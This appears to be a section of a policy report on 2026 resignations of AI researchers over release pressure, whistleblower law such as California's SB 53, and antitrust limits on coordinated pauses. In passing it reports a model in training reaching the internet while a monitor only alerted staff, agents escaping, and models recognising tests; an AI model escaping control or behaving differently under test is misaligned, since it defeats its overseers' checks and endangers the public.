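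Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* presented the February departures as warnings about safety, ethics and "companies moving too fast in the race to monetize artificial intelligence". That description matches part of Hitzig's essay but nothing in Sharma's letter. People who cite both researchers as critics of the race between developers are relying more on headlines than on what the two wrote.

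### Coxon's comparison of two companies

Jacob Coxon, who announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives".

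He gave a different reason for each company. In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thinks Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that compromises on safety are inevitable when companies compete with one another and with rising Chinese firms, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

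Coxon's comparison is valuable because few people have done the same job at two frontier developers. A pre-training researcher learns how urgently a company wants its next model and how colleagues justify the hurry, but sees less of the tests before a launch. None of the reports on Coxon's resignation mention a test that either company shortened. His statement that compromises are inevitable is a prediction based on incentives, much like the predictions of the economic models.

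Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but believed that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people. By that standard, a developer that kept working towards superintelligence would be irresponsible even if it tested every model thoroughly before release.

He was fairly hopeful about pacing agreements between American developers, which he thought warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made more feasible, according to a Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought that preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible'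 AI race*.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic was "trying its best", a kinder judgment than Coxon's.

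### Robinson and the sprint between launches

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches during his three and a half years at the company, according to The Indian Express. He resigned in October 2026 and wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

Robinson objected to iterative deployment itself. He argued that it makes some failures inevitable, and that these become more serious as models become more capable. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, describes two examples from his essay, the attack on Hugging Face and the later incident in which a model in training reached the internet. In the later incident, OpenAI's monitoring system should have blocked the model automatically but only alerted staff.

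He wanted developers to copy nuclear power stations and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. If a safeguard fails once in every 100 dangerous attempts, adding a second that fails equally often, but for unrelated reasons, reduces the failures to one in 10,000. But building and testing the second layer takes time, which a company that moves quickly from launch to launch may never set aside.

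Robinson blamed Silicon Valley's culture. In passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that the moment called for humility, which "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". None of the reports on his essay mention him claiming that a rival forced OpenAI to hurry. If culture is the cause, an agreement between developers to slow down would give OpenAI more time but would not make its managers use it well.

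The earlier trial of GPT-4 in India fits his explanation, because Microsoft skipped OpenAI's safety review before Google had announced a competing chatbot. But culture and competition are hard to separate, because customers and investors have rewarded the companies that launched early, and confident people who move quickly have risen within them. A company with no rivals could succeed with slower managers, but it might keep the ones it has.

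OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". It said it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, and was working more with outside evaluators. Its two pauses and the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra support that answer, but they don't settle the dispute. Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI repairs its safeguards after something has gone wrong, and the pauses followed such failures.

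### Zarkesh on the wish to stay ahead

Shaya Zarkesh gave the most detailed explanation of how competition affects a company that wants to be careful. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and resigned in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, he argued that Anthropic had sped up the race it was founded to make safer.

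He thinks employees sincerely believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. They can therefore see keeping it ahead as good, and justify compromises on safety to do so. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

The better Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI, the harder it becomes to justify their own company's speed, so they have a motive to believe the worst of competitors. Zarkesh thinks they also have a personal motive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. He writes that he recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after leaving.

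He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He joined more than three years after the company was founded, so he could not have seen the first of these stages himself.

He also gives two examples of safety policies that he says Anthropic dropped because of competition. The first is its commitment to pause, and the company itself cited what other developers might do when it ended that commitment. The second is its decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store what business customers send to its models. Anthropic then reversed that decision. Stored records can help a company detect misuse, so the reversal may have reduced safety, but customers also have legitimate reasons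 to want privacy. For both examples, Zarkesh links to public accounts rather than describing anything he saw in a meeting.

More broadly, he claims that Anthropic did more harm than good. He writes that it pushed the frontier forward, increased the pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on Claude's answers. He also blames its hostile view of competitors and of China for slowing cooperation. Reports that OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT because it feared a chatbot from Anthropic give some support to his claim about pressure on OpenAI. But what an employee can see inside the company is little help in judging how the industry would have developed without it.

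Zarkesh accepts part of Amodei's case for a race to the top. He credits Anthropic with doing useful safety research and setting important precedents. He also calls its embedded evaluators and its postponed training run meaningful sacrifices.

Anthropic's distrust of its rivals may be convenient, but it is justified if they really are less careful, whatever Anthropic's motives. How it responds when a rival behaves better may therefore reveal more than its opinion of that rival. Zarkesh points to OpenAI's decision in November to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text and are among the most closely guarded figures in the industry. He calls this "a true olive branch", but concedes that a pacing rule based on that measure might suit OpenAI's competitive position.

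### Weighing the testimony

The seven researchers agree that their companies, or the industry, should take more care, but they saw different things and blamed different causes.

| Person | What the person's work involved | Main cause blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google | AI research | A rival's launch |
| Leike, OpenAI | Long-term safety research | The priority given to products |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Safeguards against misuse | Pressures he did not specify |
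| Hitzig, OpenAI | Research at the company that introduced the advertising | Advertising revenue |
| Coxon, OpenAI and Anthropic | Pre-training | A race to superintelligence |
| Robinson, OpenAI | Safety reports for 12 launches | A culture of speed and confidence |
| Zarkesh, Anthropic | Training and research infrastructure | The belief that Anthropic must lead |

Only Hinton, Coxon and Zarkesh focused mainly on rivalry between developers, and none of them was in charge of testing models for release. Robinson, whose work was closest to release, blamed culture. Former staff's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit was more specific about a particular deployment than any of the resignation letters.

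In their letters, Coxon, Marks and Zarkesh all describe Anthropic's staff as convinced that less careful rivals would take over if Anthropic slowed down. The company's published policy contains the same reasoning, so outsiders can be fairly confident that this belief affects its decisions. The letters are weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because employees of one company know little about another's unreleased models and safety tests.

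The number of resignations is weak evidence of how widespread the concerns are. Suppose 2% of a company's 5,000 employees consider it reckless, and one in ten of them resigns publicly. The press would report ten warnings. It would also report ten if 20% considered the company reckless but only one in a hundred of them resigned publicly.

The resignations of autumn 2026 also influenced one another. After Coxon's departure, Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind and Joe Benton left Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato*. Robinson wrote that he agreed with "other recently departed staff". Zarkesh held hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, safety researchers and journalists before he published his letter, so it combines what he saw at Anthropic with what others told him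 later. When people have discussed a view with each other, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they had reached it separately.

Landymore notes that resignation letters often advertise the writer or a new start-up. That suspicion is fair for people who go on to compete with their old employer, but it fits most of these cases poorly. Sharma planned to study poetry, Coxon left the industry, and Hinton was past retirement age. Former employees may also own shares that would lose value if the public believed their warnings, which makes their criticism more credible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares by refusing.

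Punto Informatico raises another objection, that the critics helped build what they now condemn. Robinson had overseen safety reports that OpenAI published with the launches he later criticised. Readers may wonder why he did not object sooner, but his role also means he knew what the reports left out. According to Mint, OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, so former employees would have reason to hesitate before supporting their criticism with documents.

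### People who stayed

Current employees provide a useful check on what departing researchers say, because they have no resignation to justify. In July 2026, staff of the leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to help create the ability to slow AI development deliberately. The public list had 1,134 signatures when akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied it on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Nolan reports that the total later passed 1,300.

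Some signatories' comments resemble the resignation letters. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that AI companies seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", though he did not consider the current pace dangerous. His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety received brief, well-meant attention before everyone returned to the race. These employees were still working under the pressure they described, so bitterness after leaving cannot explain their views.

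Coxon, O'Callahan, Chughtai and Engels had all signed before they left. At least these four had therefore expressed some concern publicly while still employed, and did not resign because of a sudden change of mind.

The statement asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, so its more than 1,100 signatures do not show that the signers considered their employers reckless. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, signed it but warned that pacing "could do more harm than good" if governments or companies did it badly. He wanted careful plans in place before a crisis. Most of the comments concern the speed of development, and few mention releases.

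The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who help set the speed of the race. An executive who says competition prevents his company from slowing down may be describing a real constraint, but he is also explaining why he is not to blame. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI had suspended some of its training without an agreement. That contradicts the broadest reading of his sentence, though OpenAI never stopped all development.

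Some signatories had doubts about restricting release in particular. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced abilities into private systems that independent researchers cannot examine. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and considered a race with China the greater danger.

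Not everyone who left OpenAI objected to its speed. Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who left in 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company makes decisions quickly and then commits to them fully. He admired its willingness to change direction when it learned something new. He and Robinson describe much the same habit but judge it differently, perhaps because a product engineer sees how speed helps customers and someone writing a safety report notices the checks there was no time to do.

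Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic go further and deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. Nolan reports their argument that more capable models usually follow users' intentions better, although the consequences are worse when they do not. If so, a newer model could be safer for an ordinary customer even after a shorter test. This does not address the employees' concern about rare failures, the kind that extra testing is most likely to find.

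Almost a quarter of the July signatories, 267 people, withheld their names even though the statement was moderate and several of their bosses had signed it.

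## Why staff often speak only after leaving

An employee who thinks her company is rushing a launch has several reasons to keep quiet, and only some of them disappear when she resigns. This helps explain why the public hears mostly from people who have left, and why their statements are often so vague.

### What ends with the job

AI developers normally make staff sign agreements not to reveal internal information, which still apply after they leave. Even without a contract, the law protects trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. A former employee may therefore say that her company launches models too fast, but she risks a lawsuit if she publishes the test results that convinced her.

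Staff who resign no longer risk being fired for speaking, but they may still fear for their careers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they may hesitate to hire someone who criticised a previous employer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, so a critic may also endanger a partner's job.

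Loyalty and the hope of influence also keep people quiet. A researcher working on a launch can argue for another week of tests, but she loses that chance if she resigns. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff have leverage because companies fear losing people they would struggle to replace. Employees who reason this way complain internally first and resign only when that fails. The public would therefore hear from them only after they left, even if no contract or threat had silenced them.

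Some staff do speak openly while employed. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did so after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, although Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. Both gave opinions about the danger of AI, but neither revealed how Anthropic had handled a particular model.

Money affects when people leave. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees earn them gradually by staying. In a common arrangement, nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter does, and the rest vests monthly over the next three years. Suppose a researcher has a grant worth $4 million on these terms. She gets nothing if she resigns after eight months, but $1 million if she waits another four, and each further month adds about $83,000.

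Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares in the company had vested, according to press reports. He had joined that year, so under the common vesting arrangement he would have given up his whole grant about ten weeks before the company's stock-market debut. A colleague with the same worries but less money might have waited for the first vesting date.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Employees normally keep vested shares whatever they say about the company. Other companies often offer departing staff extra money for a promise not to criticise them. Until May 2024, OpenAI instead threatened in its exit papers to take away vested shares, which staff had already earned.

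The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Vox, as quoted in Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement to stay silent, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Because he hadn't signed, he was free to talk about its terms.

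Vox published its article on 17 May, the same week Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman replied the next day, saying that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai".

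Vox then published company documents that made Altman's ignorance harder to believe. His signature was on papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, and in two cases the company gave people only seven days to accept the exit terms. The signature does not prove he knew, since chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely.

The threat to cancel shares could have silenced people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because the company had no need to punish those who signed. OpenAI also controlled the occasional sales in which staff could exchange their shares for cash. It could have excluded a critic from those sales, making her shares very hard to use without cancelling them.

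On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout*, an online discussion, doubted that everyone had received the message, and pointed out that people who were still bound could not say so.

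Publicity led OpenAI to reverse its policy within a week of the first article, without an order from any court or regulator. But the clause became public only after somebody risked a fortune to disclose it.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

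- Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

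OpenAI had already partly met the first request by dropping its threat to vested shares. Companies had more reason to resist the fourth, since an employee who lost an internal argument could declare that the process had failed and publish the company's plans. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

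The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces American securities law. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to ask permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

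The SEC can help with only some complaints about a release, because a hurried launch is not securities fraud, though lying to investors about safety tests may be. The agency can reward people who report such fraud, whereas the proposed federal law for AI whistleblowers offers no payment, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Anthropic's staff have had more protection since the company went public, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report securities fraud.

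### Dismissals and the case for secrecy

Employees also learn from what happens to colleagues who speak out. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of when she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

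Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He says managers told him only that they objected to how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property.

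OpenAI's research leaders responded to a public letter from three safety researchers the company had fired. They said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information that went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

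Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both could be partly true, since a manager tired of a critic may enforce a rule he would overlook for somebody else. The three researchers say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the case shows the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

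OpenAI has good reasons to control what its staff share. If someone steals its model weights, it cannot get them back. A detailed account of how agents escaped could help hackers if the company has not yet fixed the flaw. Customers expect it to protect their data, and rivals could use its research to catch up. Sharing information with an evaluator such as METR is less risky than giving it to a newspaper, because the evaluator can promise confidentiality, but a company still needs to know what the evaluator has received.

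Keeping model weights and unrepaired flaws secret protects the public as well as the company, but secrecy about whether the company ran a test it had promised mostly protects the company from embarrassment.

### Reporting a danger that may be legal

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees. Federal law protects private employees only when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of illegal acts, although New York goes further. A company that brings a launch forward by a month usually breaks no law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

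California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks a promise can therefore be violating state law, and any employee may report it.

SB 53 also lets some employees report dangers that break no law. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", and the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,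 escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an attack on hospitals doesn't count, however large, if a criminal directs the model to carry it out.

Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions of California's AI law shortly before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The change excluded many of the people who learn about dangers first, because developers often hire contractors to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

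An employee who suffers retaliation for a report under SB 53 can sue, but has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision. The statute, as published by FindLaw, then requires the company to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway. A judge can intervene before the case ends, and has to consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, about 11 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

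U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and also covers former employees and contractors. It would let people report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger broke no law. They could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights. But the bill protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure, so people would still need to be careful about how they obtained and shared documents.

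The Senate had not passed the bill by early November 2026. In late September Grassley had tried to speed it through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the bill has never depended on one party's support.

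Congress could also weaken California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If California could no longer require a company to follow its safety framework, an employee could not report a breach of the framework as a violation of state law.

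European Union rules cover more people. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers, former workers and contractors who report breaches of many EU laws, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025. An engineer in California can use the channel, but European law probably would not help her if her American employer dismissed her.

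| Rules | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California law, including SB 53 | Employees | Suspected breaches of law, including of SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit, court orders, fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53's special rule for safety staff | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The same, including legal costs |
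| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, neglect of a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors, some relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Company channels and authorities, or the public in limited cases | Compensation and court orders under national law |

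Company policies fill some gaps. Later in 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In October that year, Anthropic promised that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. Such a promise can cover criticism that no statute protects, but a company can usually change its own policy.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. It must also tell its officers and directors about reports each quarter, except those a report accuses. The person who made the report may still be identifiable if only a few people knew about the problem, and the law does not explicitly forbid the company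 from trying to identify them.

### An engineer and a skipped test

Suppose an engineer in California works for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. She believes that managers moved a launch forward to beat a rival and skipped a test of whether the model could help people make biological weapons.

She has little to report about the new launch date, because a company may legally try to beat its rivals to market. But skipping the test may have broken SB 53 if the company's published framework promised it. In that case, she may tell her manager, a colleague with the authority to investigate, or a government agency such as the attorney general's office. She is protected even if she is wrong, provided she had reasonable cause for her belief. Her confidentiality agreement cannot stop her, because California law forbids contracts that prevent such reports. If the company also published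 a report claiming that it had run the test, she can report that false statement too.

Her position is weaker if the framework never promised the test, or if the company changed the framework first and published its reasons. She then has to rely on the special rule for safety staff, which probably covers a member of the biological risk team but not an engineer who builds the payment system. Even a member of that team needs reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger exists. She may not have it if the test was skipped, because nobody knows how dangerous the model is without the results. This is an awkward limit in a safety law, because staff have less to report when their company does less testing.

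Whether the special rule helps staff also depends on which test was skipped. It would not help anyone at the company if managers had skipped a test of how the model talks to users about suicide. Many people might die as a result, but over several years rather than in a single incident of the kind that SB 53 describes.

While she still has her job, the engineer can ask a lawyer in confidence which of these rules applies. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially reveal a secret to a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not cover revealing secrets about a launch she considers legal but reckless.

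She takes a much greater risk if she tells a journalist or a friend at the rival company, because SB 53 does not protect either disclosure. Outside evaluators are not protected recipients either, so she would need her employer's permission to share confidential information with them. It is also unclear whether SB 53 would protect her if she went to a member of Congress, because it covers reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term. The federal bill names Congress.

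After she resigns, her employer can no longer dismiss her, and she can publicly criticise its haste unless she has signed a non-disparagement clause. But her legal protection may be less certain if she waits until she has left to report the skipped test to the authorities. SB 53's special rule refers to employees and does not mention former ones, whereas the federal bill covers both.

A departing employee who publishes a resignation letter can write that competition has made her company careless, but she may have to leave out which test it skipped, what the test was meant to find and how she knows. Readers would then have little reason to believe her over a company that says it tested the model thoroughly, even if she had already given the attorney general the details.

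## Agreements between competitors and rules that bind them all

Two developers that would both rather wait than race could agree to wait, but in the United States such an agreement might break antitrust law. Even a legal agreement would probably fail unless each company could check what the other was doing. Some developers and many of their staff therefore want governments to set rules that bind every frontier developer. Whether a rule relieves the pressure to release depends largely on whether a careless company can still gain by ignoring it.

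### Why rivals may not simply agree to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering why the companies made them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as illegal per se. Competitors who promise each other not to develop or release a product are limiting output, which the Supreme Court ordinarily condemns as firmly as price fixing.

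Judges have good reason to suspect such promises. Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion a month from their current models, and each would have to cut its price by a fifth once the other launched a better model. If they sold the same amount either way, a joint delay of three months would save each $600 million, even if neither did any extra testing. Their customers would pay that money and wait longer for the better models.

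Companies also can't count on persuading a judge that the delay makes the public safer. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no dealings with the companies. But a developer still risks years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

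The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If the companies sign a contract to stop together, the risk is high. Each company could instead sign its own contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

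Lawyers cannot easily design a pause that avoids this problem. A pause works better if companies make firm commitments, notify their rivals, allow inspections and punish cheating, but each of these steps also helps a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Companies run less antitrust risk when they cooperate on safety research, because this usually doesn't reduce what customers can buy. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power, and common technical standards. Some cooperation already takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also carried out a joint safety evaluation in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that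 they used only models they had already released, and suggests that they may have feared attracting regulators' attention.

Research and restraint are not always easy to tell apart. A common standard that required a month of testing before every launch would delay products much as a pause does. A company that shares test results for an unreleased model also shows its rivals what it is about to sell.

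### Getting permission to cooperate

The government could reassure companies most quickly by issuing guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into such collaboration. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason, but judges, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs would not have to follow them.

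Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department views a particular plan under antitrust law. A letter is more definite than general guidance, but it covers only the plan they describe. They would need to get it before an emergency, since a developer that has just found a dangerous ability in a model can't wait months for a reply.

Congress could give developers stronger protection from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, judges apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes amending it to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. He also suggests copying a 2015 cybersecurity law that exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information about cyber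 threats. A similar exemption would let developers warn each other about a dangerous ability, but it would not let them agree to stop selling a product.

Any exemption could become a cover for collusion. Felstead shares this concern and opposes a general exemption for AI developers. He would allow a joint pause only for specific reasons, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and only with a time limit and a process that others can review. These conditions would stop the two developers in the example from calling a pause whenever prices came under pressure. They might still exaggerate a danger to save $600 million each, so an outside tester who gains nothing from the delay should make the decision.

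Antitrust law explains only part of the companies' reluctance to wait. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Any developer could lawfully have paused alone, but none did. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. An antitrust exemption would mainly help companies that already want a binding agreement and know how they would enforce it.

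### What an agreement would have to specify

When Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June 2026, it wrote that an agreement must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors could check compliance with those treaties by counting missiles, but AI developers would have to find something else that outsiders can measure.

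A cap on computing power is comparatively easy to check, because a large training run needs data centres full of chips and a lot of electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, so a fixed cap would permit more capable models every year. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly, though a model may recognise that it is being tested, and testers look only for abilities they have thought of. A compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it doesn't require measuring its abilities, but enforcing the wait requires knowing when training ended and what the staff did with the model afterwards.

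An embedded evaluator could compare a company's declarations with the records on its computers. The evaluator could also ask chip suppliers and cloud companies how much computing power they had provided to the company, which would make it harder to hide a project. Employees who could safely report a secret training run would add another check.

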